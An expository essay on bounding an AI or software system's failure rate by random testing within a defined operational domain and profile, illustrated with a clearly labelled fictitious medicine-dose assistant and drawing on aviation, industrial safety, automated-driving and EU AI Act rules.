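# Bounding a system's failure rate by testing it within a fixed operational domain

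## What it means to bound a failure rate

Bounding a system's failure rate means using test results to put an upper bound on how often it fails. A tester runs the system on cases picked at random from its intended uses, counts the failures, and calculates from the count how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The system passes if that upper bound is at or below a limit that a regulator set beforehand. Arms inspectors, drug regulators and safety engineers have used such tests for decades, and some researchers now want regulators to certify AI systems the same way.

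An invented example makes the idea concrete. A company wants to sell an AI assistant that answers questions about medicine doses: how much paracetamol a child of 14 kilograms may take, say, or whether to double up after a missed blood-pressure tablet. The regulator will let the assistant onto the market only if at most 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and it asks for 95% confidence on that point. (The assistant, the company, the regulator and all their figures are fictitious.) If the test succeeds, the company may state:

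> With 95% confidence, on questions drawn from this profile, at most 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous.

### The parts of the claim

That sentence combines a failure, a rate, a domain, a profile and a confidence level. The domain is implicit, because a profile always covers some domain.

A *trial* is one use of the system under test. For the assistant, it is one question and its answer. For a reactor's shutdown system, it is one demand to shut down, and for software that runs continuously, it can be an hour of running. The method requires every trial to be judged a failure or not, so testers must define "dangerous" before testing starts. An answer that gives ten times the right dose is easy to judge, but one that is right for most adults and omits a warning about kidney disease is harder.

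The *failure rate*, *p*, is the true probability that a trial drawn from the operational profile ends in failure. No finite test can determine *p* exactly. The *acceptable rate*, δ, is the highest failure rate the regulator will accept. The regulator chooses δ before the test; here it is 0.001.

The *operational domain* is the range of inputs and conditions to which the test and its claim apply. For the assistant, it might be questions in English about the 200 best-selling medicines. The company's claim would then not cover a question about chemotherapy, which lies outside the domain. The domain should include untidy inputs as well as those the designers had in mind. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a guide for engineers who assess safety software, includes in the domain any anomalous data that faults elsewhere in a larger system might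 pass on. The nearest equivalent for the assistant would be garbled or half-finished questions.

The *operational profile* is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in use within the domain. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions about infants and never errs on anything else. If infants account for 5% of questions, *p* is 1 in 2,000 and the assistant is within the limit. If they account for 20%, *p* is 1 in 500, twice the limit, even though the software and the domain are the same. A failure rate therefore applies to a system under a particular profile, and a company that quotes the rate without the profile has given incomplete information.

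Ladkin and Littlewood describe industrial programs that have a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's operating records don't contain that combination. A customer whose inputs match the records, except that they occasionally include the combination, will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the tested one, not just similar.

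Bounding a language model's failure rate also requires specifying the system itself. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which develops certificates for models that grade other models' output, ties each certificate to one combination of text-generating model, sampling settings, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and mix of user prompts. Anyone who changes the generator, its settings or the mix has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution. The mix may contain any prompts, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, as long as it stays the same between certification and use.

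The *confidence level*, written 1 − α, is the share of repeated tests in which the method would give a correct bound. α is the permitted share of incorrect bounds, here 5%.

### Observed rate, estimate and upper bound

Suppose the company asks the assistant 30 questions drawn at random from the profile and gets no dangerous answer. The *observed rate* is 0 in 30, which describes only those 30 questions.

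An *estimate* is a best guess at *p*, and it may be too high or too low. The simplest estimate is the observed failure rate, which here is zero, but few people would believe that *p* is zero after only 30 questions. Laplace's rule of succession instead adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the count, which gives 1 in 32, or about 3%.

An *upper bound* is the value that the tester claims, at a stated confidence level, the failure rate does not exceed. After 30 trials without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10%.

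| Trials, with no failures | Observed rate | Laplace's estimate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.033% | 0.0998% |

The observed rate is the same in every row, but the upper bound reflects that the last row has a hundred times as much evidence as the first. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run, one with no failures, would have only a 5% chance. An assistant that gave a dangerous answer to 1 question in 20, fifty times the limit, would still answer 30 questions without a failure about one time in five, so 30 clean answers do little to rule it out. It would practically never get through 300.

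When a test produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, and the statistician Hanley described it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30, though even at 20 it gives 15%, against an exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, because some of the series were so small. For the dose assistant, a test with no failures needs about 3,000 questions to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

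A high upper bound after a short test reflects a lack of data, and the system may still fail rarely. Eypasch and colleagues make this point about surgery, where a small series gives a larger bound even if the true risk is no higher. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in the trials and surfaced only after the drug went on sale. Because this treats an upper bound as an estimate, some of these side effects can look more common than they are, as the review warns.

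### What the 95% refers to

Suppose 1,000 laboratories test the same assistant, each with its own fresh draw of 3,000 questions, and the true value of *p* is slightly above 1 in 1,000, so the assistant should not pass. About 50 of the laboratories will, by chance, see no dangerous answers and report an incorrect upper bound of just under 1 in 1,000. The other 950 or so will see at least one dangerous answer and compute a higher bound, which will be correct. No laboratory can tell from its own results whether its bound is correct.

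The 95% is the minimum share of laboratories expected to announce a true bound, not the probability that this particular assistant is safe. The share can be higher. If *p* had been 1 in 2,000, every laboratory would have announced a true bound, because a test of 3,000 questions cannot give a bound much below 1 in 1,000.

The standards body ASTM illustrates the same property with real samples. Experimenters each took one of 21 bags and computed a 95% interval for the share of orange items in the population the bags came from. Twenty of the intervals contained the true share and one did not, a miss rate of 4.76%, which is close to the 5% that 95% intervals allow.

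The 95% applies only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations. In practice, incorrect assumptions probably cause more trouble than bad luck does. If the 1,000 laboratories all drew their questions from last year's profile, or all overlooked the same sort of dangerous answer, far more than 50 of them could be wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

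### How the claim differs from a proof and from a benchmark score

A proof would be stronger than a test result because it covers every input in the stated range, including inputs that no tester would have thought of. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical tests, describes how Katz and colleagues used automated logical solvers to verify exact safety properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance. Levy and Perl see two obstacles to wider use of such proofs. The computation becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and the prover needs full access to the network's internals, which companies rarely grant. For the dose assistant, somebody would also have to write "dangerous answer" as a formula, and it is hard to see how.

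A statistical bound does not guarantee correct behavior on every input, so an assistant can meet the bound and still fail every time on some questions. Suppose it is always wrong about one pair of drugs, and 1 user in 5,000 asks about that pair. This adds only 0.0002 to *p*, well within the limit, but anyone who knows the question can get the dangerous answer whenever they ask it.

A benchmark score is also weaker than a bound, because it is only an observed rate on a fixed list of questions. If the assistant answered all 3,000 questions of a dose benchmark safely, the 0.1% upper bound in the table above would hold only for questions drawn at random from the profile. People who compile benchmarks often choose questions because they are difficult or because they are easy to mark, so the list may look nothing like what users ask.

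Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish two quantities that a single score tends to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the listed questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of this work, compares the two for several language models on a set of difficult science questions. The margins of uncertainty are wider for generalized accuracy because they account for chance in which questions were included. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not over the wider population. Even generalized accuracy would not be enough to bound the dose assistant's failure rate, since patients may type in a different mix of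 questions from the population the benchmark represents.

Turning a score into a bound requires a sampling plan. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, describes one. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws a number of them independently, judges each response, and computes a confidence interval for the true rate by the Clopper–Pearson method (1934), which also handles tests in which some trials fail. The example claim in *Lumos* is that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. This claim differs from the one about doses only in its numbers and choice of prompts.

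### Where such tests come from, and why AI regulation wants them

This reasoning is older than software. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* credits Dodge and Romig with popularizing the inspection of goods by random sample, which the US military applied to bullets in the Second World War. Firing a bullet uses it up, so inspectors could not test them all, but shipping untested bullets risked sending duds into battle. They therefore fired a sample and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result. NIST stresses that the main purpose was to decide whether a lot was acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A regulator with a fixed δ faces much the same decision. Engineers later applied the approach to life testing, which is concerned with how long an item lasts. DoD's *Factors and Procedures for Applying the MIL-STD-105D Plans* adapts a set of military sampling plans to that purpose.

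Drug regulators reason similarly about side effects. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline accepts 100 patients followed for a year as part of a new drug's safety data. If none has a serious adverse reaction, this counts under the guideline as reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is no greater than 3%. The rule of three gives the same bound for 100 trials.

In industrial safety, the standard IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities for functions such as emergency shutdown, and one of its annexes suggests using a record of past operation as evidence that software is reliable enough. But Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated to assessors that the software met the reliability target it inherited from its safety function.

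Bounding failure rates has become relevant to AI regulation because AI laws require risk to be acceptable without quantifying it. Levy and Perl criticize the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the Council of Europe's convention on AI for this. They propose that an authority set δ and the domain, and that a statistical test then compute an upper bound on the failure rate to compare with δ. A tester only needs to supply inputs and observe outputs, so the method works on proprietary models and on models too large for proof. The main drawback, which Levy and Perl acknowledge, is that the result is only as good as the sampling.

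Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. This precedent shows that a regulator can commit to a figure, but it is weaker support for testing, because DO-178, the aviation software standard they praise, works largely by requiring a traceable development process.

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, on risk management, already requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, and to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify a metric or a threshold, so someone would still have to decide which of the dose assistant's answers count as dangerous and explain why 1 in 1,000 is few enough.

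## Defining a failure and setting the acceptable rate

Testers can use statistics to bound the rate of any event they can recognise and count, but deciding which events are failures and what rate is acceptable requires judgements about harm. Someone has to make these judgements before the first trial, because a company that has already seen the results has a reason to define inconvenient outcomes as acceptable.

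### What counts as a failure

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis on certifying machine learning for helicopters, uses a broad definition of failure from aviation, in which an item fails when it can no longer function as intended, whether it stops working or works incorrectly. Under this definition, the dose assistant fails both when it refuses a reasonable question and when it gives ten times the right dose. The regulator in the invented example limits only dangerous answers, so most refusals don't count toward the limit.

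An assistant that refused every question would therefore pass. The regulator can prevent this with a second limit, for instance that the assistant may refuse or dodge at most 5% of the questions a pharmacist could answer. Vague, unhelpful answers should count toward this limit too. But a few refusals are dangerous. If a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed a handful of iron tablets, and the assistant refuses to discuss medical matters and doesn't tell the parent to call for help, testers should count the refusal as a dangerous answer.

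The failure rate also depends on whether refused questions count in the denominator. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions, refuses half of them and answers 8 of the others dangerously. The rate is 0.8 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions received, which is within the limit, but 1.6 per 1,000 questions answered, which exceeds it. The company and the regulator have to agree beforehand on which denominator to use.

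A driverless vehicle's equivalent of a refusal is a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it stops in a safe place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires a vehicle to do this when it reaches the edge of its operational domain. A vehicle that stopped this way at every junction would have a very low collision rate but would be useless as transport.

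Near misses are harder to classify. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a chemical reactor whose temperature sensor briefly gives a false high reading. The safety function should open a relief valve in response but doesn't. Nobody is in danger, because the reactor was never hot. The failure counts against the safety function's reliability but not against what IEC 61508 calls "software safety integrity", because the standard restricts that term to dangerous failures. The dose assistant raises the same problem whenever it gives a dose so absurd that any user would notice and ignore it. Testers can't observe what users do next, so the workable rule is probably to judge each answer by what would happen to someone who followed it.

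Near misses can be useful even when they aren't counted as failures. In its guidance on the driving rules, the JRC, the European Commission's science service, describes how developers can search recorded trips for events in which the vehicle almost failed to meet a pass criterion, then build new test scenarios around them.

Where a system outputs a number, someone must also decide which errors are tolerable and which count as failures. Dalla Corte proposes an "exceedance rate", which counts the outputs beyond a set threshold. The dose assistant would need different thresholds for different drugs. A healthy adult who takes 20% too much paracetamol once will rarely be harmed, but digoxin, a heart drug, has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a toxic one.

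### When one count mixes different harms

Suppose one assistant gives a potentially fatal answer to 9 questions in 10,000 and makes no other errors. A second assistant gives no potentially fatal answers, but 12 of its answers in 10,000 would cause a day of nausea. If "dangerous" covers both harms, the first assistant meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the second exceeds it.

Aviation avoids this by sorting failures into severity classes and setting a limit for each. The guidance for large aircraft sets the limit at about 10⁻³ per flight hour (once in 1,000 hours) for a minor failure condition, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which would typically destroy the aircraft and kill several people.

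A regulator could do the same for doses, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 for all dangerous answers and 1 in 100,000 for potentially fatal ones. If 3,000 trials produce no dangerous answers, the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 also applies to potentially fatal answers, since they are among the dangerous ones, but the test does not show that they are any rarer. By the rule of three, the stricter limit requires about 300,000 trials without a potentially fatal answer.

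If two separate bounds each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that both hold can require 97.5% on each, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit from about 3,000 to about 3,700.

Another option is to keep one count but weight each failure by its harm, so that a fatal answer scores 100 and one that causes nausea scores 1. The result is an average harm score, not a failure rate, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it directly. If the test finds no failures, the cautious assumption is that any it missed were of the worst kind, which makes the bound on the average score 100 times the bound on the failure rate. The bound therefore scales with the largest weight, which somebody still has to choose.

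The EU driving rules address mixed harms partly by requiring evidence at two levels. A manufacturer has to show that its system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Good performance on empty roads therefore can't make up for poor performance around cyclists. The JRC's guidance also lets a manufacturer calculate the remaining risk separately for each kind of harm, such as deaths, injuries or property damage. It warns that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the worst events, so a limit for deaths may rest on less data than a limit for property damage.

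### Where acceptable rates come from

Aviation regulators based their target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on accident records. They observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to failures of aircraft systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, a figure they acknowledged was arbitrary, and split the target equally among them, so 10⁻⁹ applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft.

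IEC 61508 starts from the hazard that a safety function guards against. Imagine a plant where the pressure rises dangerously once in 10 years, and whose operator will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions that act on demand and another for functions that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the limits:

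| Level | Failure rate per demand must be below | Failure rate per hour must be below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The dose assistant's limit is the SIL 3 limit per demand. But Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard recommends development methods for software and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its inherited target.

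For automated driving, the human driver is a more intuitive benchmark. Regulation 2022/1426 defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and must consider, where available, accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation that "could be considered", but the manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is as safe.

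How demanding this standard is depends on which human drivers it is based on. The JRC explains that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregated EU accident data and doesn't consider how careful, competent drivers perform. The data include accidents involving drunk and exhausted drivers, so a vehicle could match the figure and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The JRC also notes that society is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than of crashes by ordinary ones, and suggests tightening the criteria over time.

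The regulation is still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026 without changing the passage on acceptance criteria. The amendment added rules for automated valet parking, in which the vehicle parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these vehicles, which must avoid all collisions with anything on or crossing their path in the direction of driving. No finite number of test runs can demonstrate a collision rate of zero, so in practice the authority checks this requirement in selected scenarios.

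The new United Nations rules rely even less on numbers. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulation, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts under separate treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft, provisionally No. 185, on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

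UN News (2026) summarised the requirement as performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft technical regulation. The manufacturer instead presents a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, describes both texts as emphasising the safety case and relying less on strict pass and fail criteria. A proposed amendment to the UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore arrive at different values of δ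 for the same city.

The EU's AI Act covers a far wider range of systems and contains no acceptable rate either. Article 9 requires the risk from each hazard, as well as the total risk, to be acceptable. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so buyers can see what they are getting, but the declared level is not a minimum. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting standards to support these articles. Those standards have to cover recruitment software and credit scoring as well as medical tools, so they are unlikely to set a single acceptable rate.

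Providers have some time to choose their own thresholds. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Converting between units

A rate means little until one knows what it is a rate per. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much the unit can change the number. Control software in an aircraft may process 10 or more inputs a second, and in their model a single wrong output fails the whole mission. If *p* is the failure rate per input, *K* the number of inputs per unit of time and *t* the length of the mission, the probability *P* that the mission fails is

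> *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*)

which, for small *p*, rearranges to

> *p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*Kt*) ≈ *P* / (*Kt*)

A 10-hour mission at 10 inputs a second contains 360,000 inputs. To limit the chance of failure during the mission to 10⁻⁹, the failure rate per input must be no higher than 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli also consider a slower system that receives one input a minute and may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its limit is 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹ per input, about 6,000 times higher. The slower inputs account for a factor of 600, and the other factor of ten arises because 10⁻⁹ per hour is a weaker requirement than 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission.

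The formula assumes that failures on different inputs are independent, which is doubtful when inputs arrive a tenth of a second apart and are nearly identical. If they aren't independent, the per-input limit may be stricter than necessary, but it is still safe, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the number of inputs times the average failure rate per input. A system that meets *P*/(*Kt*) per input therefore also meets *P* for the mission, however the failures cluster.

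The dose assistant's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 questions still allows 50 dangerous answers a day in a service that handles 50,000 questions a day. At that rate, a patient who asks 200 questions a year has an 18% chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer that year, if the failures are independent and the patient's questions are typical.

The two columns of the SIL table are connected in a similar way. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 demand in 1,000 lets a hazard through about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, close to the SIL 3 limit for continuous operation. With a demand every day, the same function would let through 365 times as many hazards, and the limit per demand would understate the danger.

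Converting a rate per hour to a rate per mile requires an average speed. The EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals about 0.32 deaths per 100 million miles for a vehicle that averages 50 km/h, and about 0.64 for one that averages 25 km/h. A manufacturer of slow shuttles would therefore find the hourly limit easier to meet than an equivalent limit per mile.

The unit can determine whether a test is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, cites a requirement of 4.61 million trials without failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. If each trial is one input, a test rig like the one Ashmore describes, which ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, would finish in about four hours. If each trial is an hour of operation, one machine would have to run continuously for more than 500 years. For machine learning in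 aircraft, the conversion from inputs to hours is still unfinished, and Dalla Corte lists a probability of failure per flight hour among future developments.

### Who should set the rate, and whether to publish it

The company knows its system best and often holds the only good data on how people use it, but it also profits from a lenient δ. The EU driving rules let the manufacturer set the criteria despite this conflict of interest, and require an approval authority to review them to limit its effect. Levy and Perl would instead have an authority fix δ before testing. Their approach seems better for the dose assistant, because patients bear the risk and a public body can at least claim to decide on their behalf. The authority would still need the company's data to know what δ is achievable.

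Publishing the figure lets testers calculate the number of trials in advance. It also means that two products that pass have met the same limit, provided they share a definition of failure and a profile. Ashmore adds that a realistic figure helps engineers decide where to focus their effort. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low rate, so C appears to be the weak point and they work on that. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup fail together at 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, and engineers should work on them instead. A figure accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show this.

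Yet Ashmore doubts that standards will ever make such figures compulsory, since the methods for checking them don't suit every kind of software. This objection is serious because a published limit that no test can verify encourages companies to show compliance only in their paperwork. A limit may also become a target, so that a company able to reach 1 in 10,000 stops improving at 1 in 1,000. It gives everyone an incentive to define failure more narrowly. National law matters too, and Sidley notes that US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which the UN's flexible approach is not.

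These objections count against setting a single figure for every system, or a figure that testing can't check. They are weaker against a limit for one narrow use, set at a rate that 3,000 questions can check. A statistical test needs a value of δ, so the company has to choose one even if it doesn't publish it, and keeping it secret only limits who can challenge it. Under the EU driving rules, the manufacturer files its acceptance criteria with the approval authority and may keep the supporting analysis on its own premises for inspectors to read, and passengers may see neither.

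## Choosing the domain and the distribution of test cases

With the limit set at 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, the testers still have to decide which questions to ask and in what proportions. Suppose the dose assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 questions about adults and to 1 in 100 questions about children. If *w* is the share of questions that concern children, the overall failure rate is

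> *p* = 0.0001 × (1 − *w*) + 0.01 × *w*

| Share of questions about children | Failure rate | Compared with the limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | below |
| 5% | 0.0006 | below |
| 9.1% | 0.0010 | equal |
| 20% | 0.0021 | above |

The rows have the same domain and differ only in profile, as in the earlier example of questions about infants. If children's questions make up 1% of the test, the company has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a failure. If they make up 20%, the chance is about 1 in 500. A company that tests at 1% could therefore easily pass, then sell to a public that asks at 20%, for whom the product fails twice as often as the limit allows.

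The shares also need a defined domain. "20% about children" has no definite meaning until someone decides whether questions about chemotherapy or a dog's medicine count towards the total.

### Ways to specify the domain

Vehicle regulators use the term *operational design domain* (ODD) for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. Under the draft UN technical regulation that Sidley analysed, the manufacturer has to describe the geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. A manufacturer might, for example, specify "motorways in Austria, wet or dry, by day or night, at up to 110 km/h". Testers would then know that a wet motorway at night belongs in the test, but not how many of the test hours should be wet, dark or both.

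Combinations of conditions matter because some are rare. Dalla Corte, adapting a definition from the European aviation regulator, calls a situation a corner case if it has rare values for at least two of the domain's parameters. If 2% of driving hours have heavy rain, 5% are on unlit roads, and the two are independent, then 1 hour in 1,000 has both. A 3,000-hour test would include about three such hours, too few to show much about how the system performs in them.

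A *scenario catalogue* lists specific situations, such as a car cutting in or a child running out from behind a van. An authority can put every vehicle through the same list, which makes the vehicles easy to compare. But handling 500 scenarios out of 500 doesn't establish any bound on a vehicle's failures per hour, because somebody chose the scenarios instead of drawing them from traffic. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency's suppliers, lets testers pick cases by hand to follow up a suspicion but excludes those cases from the reliability calculation. It also mentions a more cautious rule, which counts a hand-picked case only if it fails.

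To get a bound from a catalogue, testers would need the frequency of each scenario, the distribution of speeds and distances within it, and the share of driving that no scenario covers. If they know nothing about how the system behaves in that share, the safe assumption is that it always fails there, so they have to add the whole share to the bound. For the dose assistant, a catalogue of question types that missed 1 question in 2,000 would account for half the limit before the test began.

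*Logged use* already records how often each kind of case occurs. Littlewood and Strigini think it may be the best source when a new version replaces a system already running in the same environment. But it contains few rare events. They imagine a plant whose safety shutdown system has faced ten real demands since the plant opened, which gives the testers of its replacement only ten realistic cases. People also change their habits when a product changes. For example, records of calls to a pharmacist's telephone line would probably contain few of the questions that people would type but are too embarrassed to ask aloud.

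For medical products, the natural way to start defining the domain is with a *patient population*, such as adults over 65 with high blood pressure. But the system's inputs also depend on how data is collected from those patients. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) point out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the definition must also cover matters such as the specification of the X-ray machine and the way staff position the patient. Similarly, if testers of the dose assistant take one question from each patient, they will under-represent the patients who ask most often, who probably have many prescriptions and complicated doses.

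Testers can also choose some inputs and define the domain as *small perturbations* of them, such as a photograph in which each pixel may change slightly or a dose question with one or two typing errors. Levy and Perl use a domain of this kind. A computer can produce the variations easily, and it is clear which inputs belong to the domain. But the domain leaves out every input that isn't a near-copy of a chosen one, so the choice of starting inputs matters as much as it does in a scenario catalogue. Testing random variations also doesn't show what the worst variation would do, which is what an attacker would look for.

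### Building the operational profile

Littlewood and Strigini describe three practical ways to state how often each input occurs. Testers can give a formula, such as a normal distribution for the weight of a part on an assembly line. They can divide the inputs into a manageable number of groups and list each group's share. Or they can specify a process that produces the inputs, such as a simulator or a recording of past use. Testers can also combine these methods. For the dose assistant, they might list shares for each age band and medicine, then draw the wording from a file of real questions.

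The shares have to be set for combinations of characteristics, because characteristics are often correlated. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% are pregnant, so a test generator that treats these facts as independent makes 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men. It is harder to notice when a generator produces too few cases of a combination. Suppose 20% of the assistant's questions concern people over 75 and 10% concern people with kidney disease. A generator that assumes independence gives 2% of its questions to people with both, but kidney disease is more common in old age, so the true share might be 7%. The test would then contain less than a third of the questions it needs about these patients, for whom an ordinary dose can be too high.

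Chance also distorts the mix of test cases. If 1% of questions concern children, a random draw of 3,000 questions will contain 30 about children on average, but 22 or 38 would not be surprising. Testers can avoid this by drawing exactly 30 questions about children and 2,970 others, a method called proportional stratified sampling. The upper bound from a run with no failures remains valid, because fixing the numbers this way cannot increase the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every test.

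A standard goodness-of-fit test can check whether the generated questions match the intended shares, but not whether those shares match real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that there is no definitive way to measure a testing profile's accuracy, even after the system has been in operation, though they still recommend comparing the profile with actual use to catch gross differences. The accuracy testers need depends on the limit. If the profile omits 1 question in 100,000, this can add at most 0.00001 to the failure rate, which is 1% of the dose assistant's limit but ten times a limit of one in a million.

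Littlewood and Strigini want the customer to approve the profile as part of the software's written requirements, partly to prevent a dispute if the software later proves unreliable because actual use differs from the profile. For the dose assistant, the regulator would have to approve the profile, since patients can't.

### The functional-trustworthiness proposal and its audit catalogue

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Nessler and colleagues argued in a position paper that the draft required extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. Their alternative, *functional trustworthiness*, requires a definition of the application domain that lets testers draw random samples from it, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent random draws. Co-author Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company,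 and TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) demanded that such an evaluation form the "indispensable and binding core" of a conformity assessment. The company has a commercial interest in mandatory testing, but the argument can be judged separately.

Nobody can list the probability of every possible X-ray or dose question, so Nessler and colleagues define the domain's distribution by a sampling procedure. The developer explains in words how someone could, at least in theory, collect one random case at a time. The explanation must be clear enough that independent engineers who know the field would interpret it the same way.

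Choosing test questions by picking a random minute from last year and taking the next question anyone typed gives extra weight to questions that follow a long gap, most of which people probably ask at night. Numbering all of last year's questions and drawing numbers at random avoids this problem.

Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a set is used to decide whether a product may be sold, nobody can rule out that some information about it has been used in training. They want testers to draw the cases after training has finished. Every product then needs newly collected and newly judged cases, and they accept that this will often take a lot of work.

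TÜV AUSTRIA and researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz have been developing an audit catalogue based on these ideas since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form. The catalogue requires the developer to state the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs (such as camera settings and resolution), and the sampling procedure.

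They explain why a sampling procedure is needed using the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. Of these parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. Suppose the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Its expected accuracy on a simple random sample is 80%, but on a sample with equal numbers of each colour it would score 50%. To score 80% on that second sample, a system would have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly. A factory that makes mostly red parts therefore can't interpret "80% accurate" without knowing how the testers drew the sample.

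The domain is defined in words, so two readers may disagree about whether a case belongs to it. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would read the definition. This standard seems reasonable for ordinary cases, but it will help less at the edges of the domain, where readers disagree most. Schweighofer and colleagues note that developers also have the least training data there.

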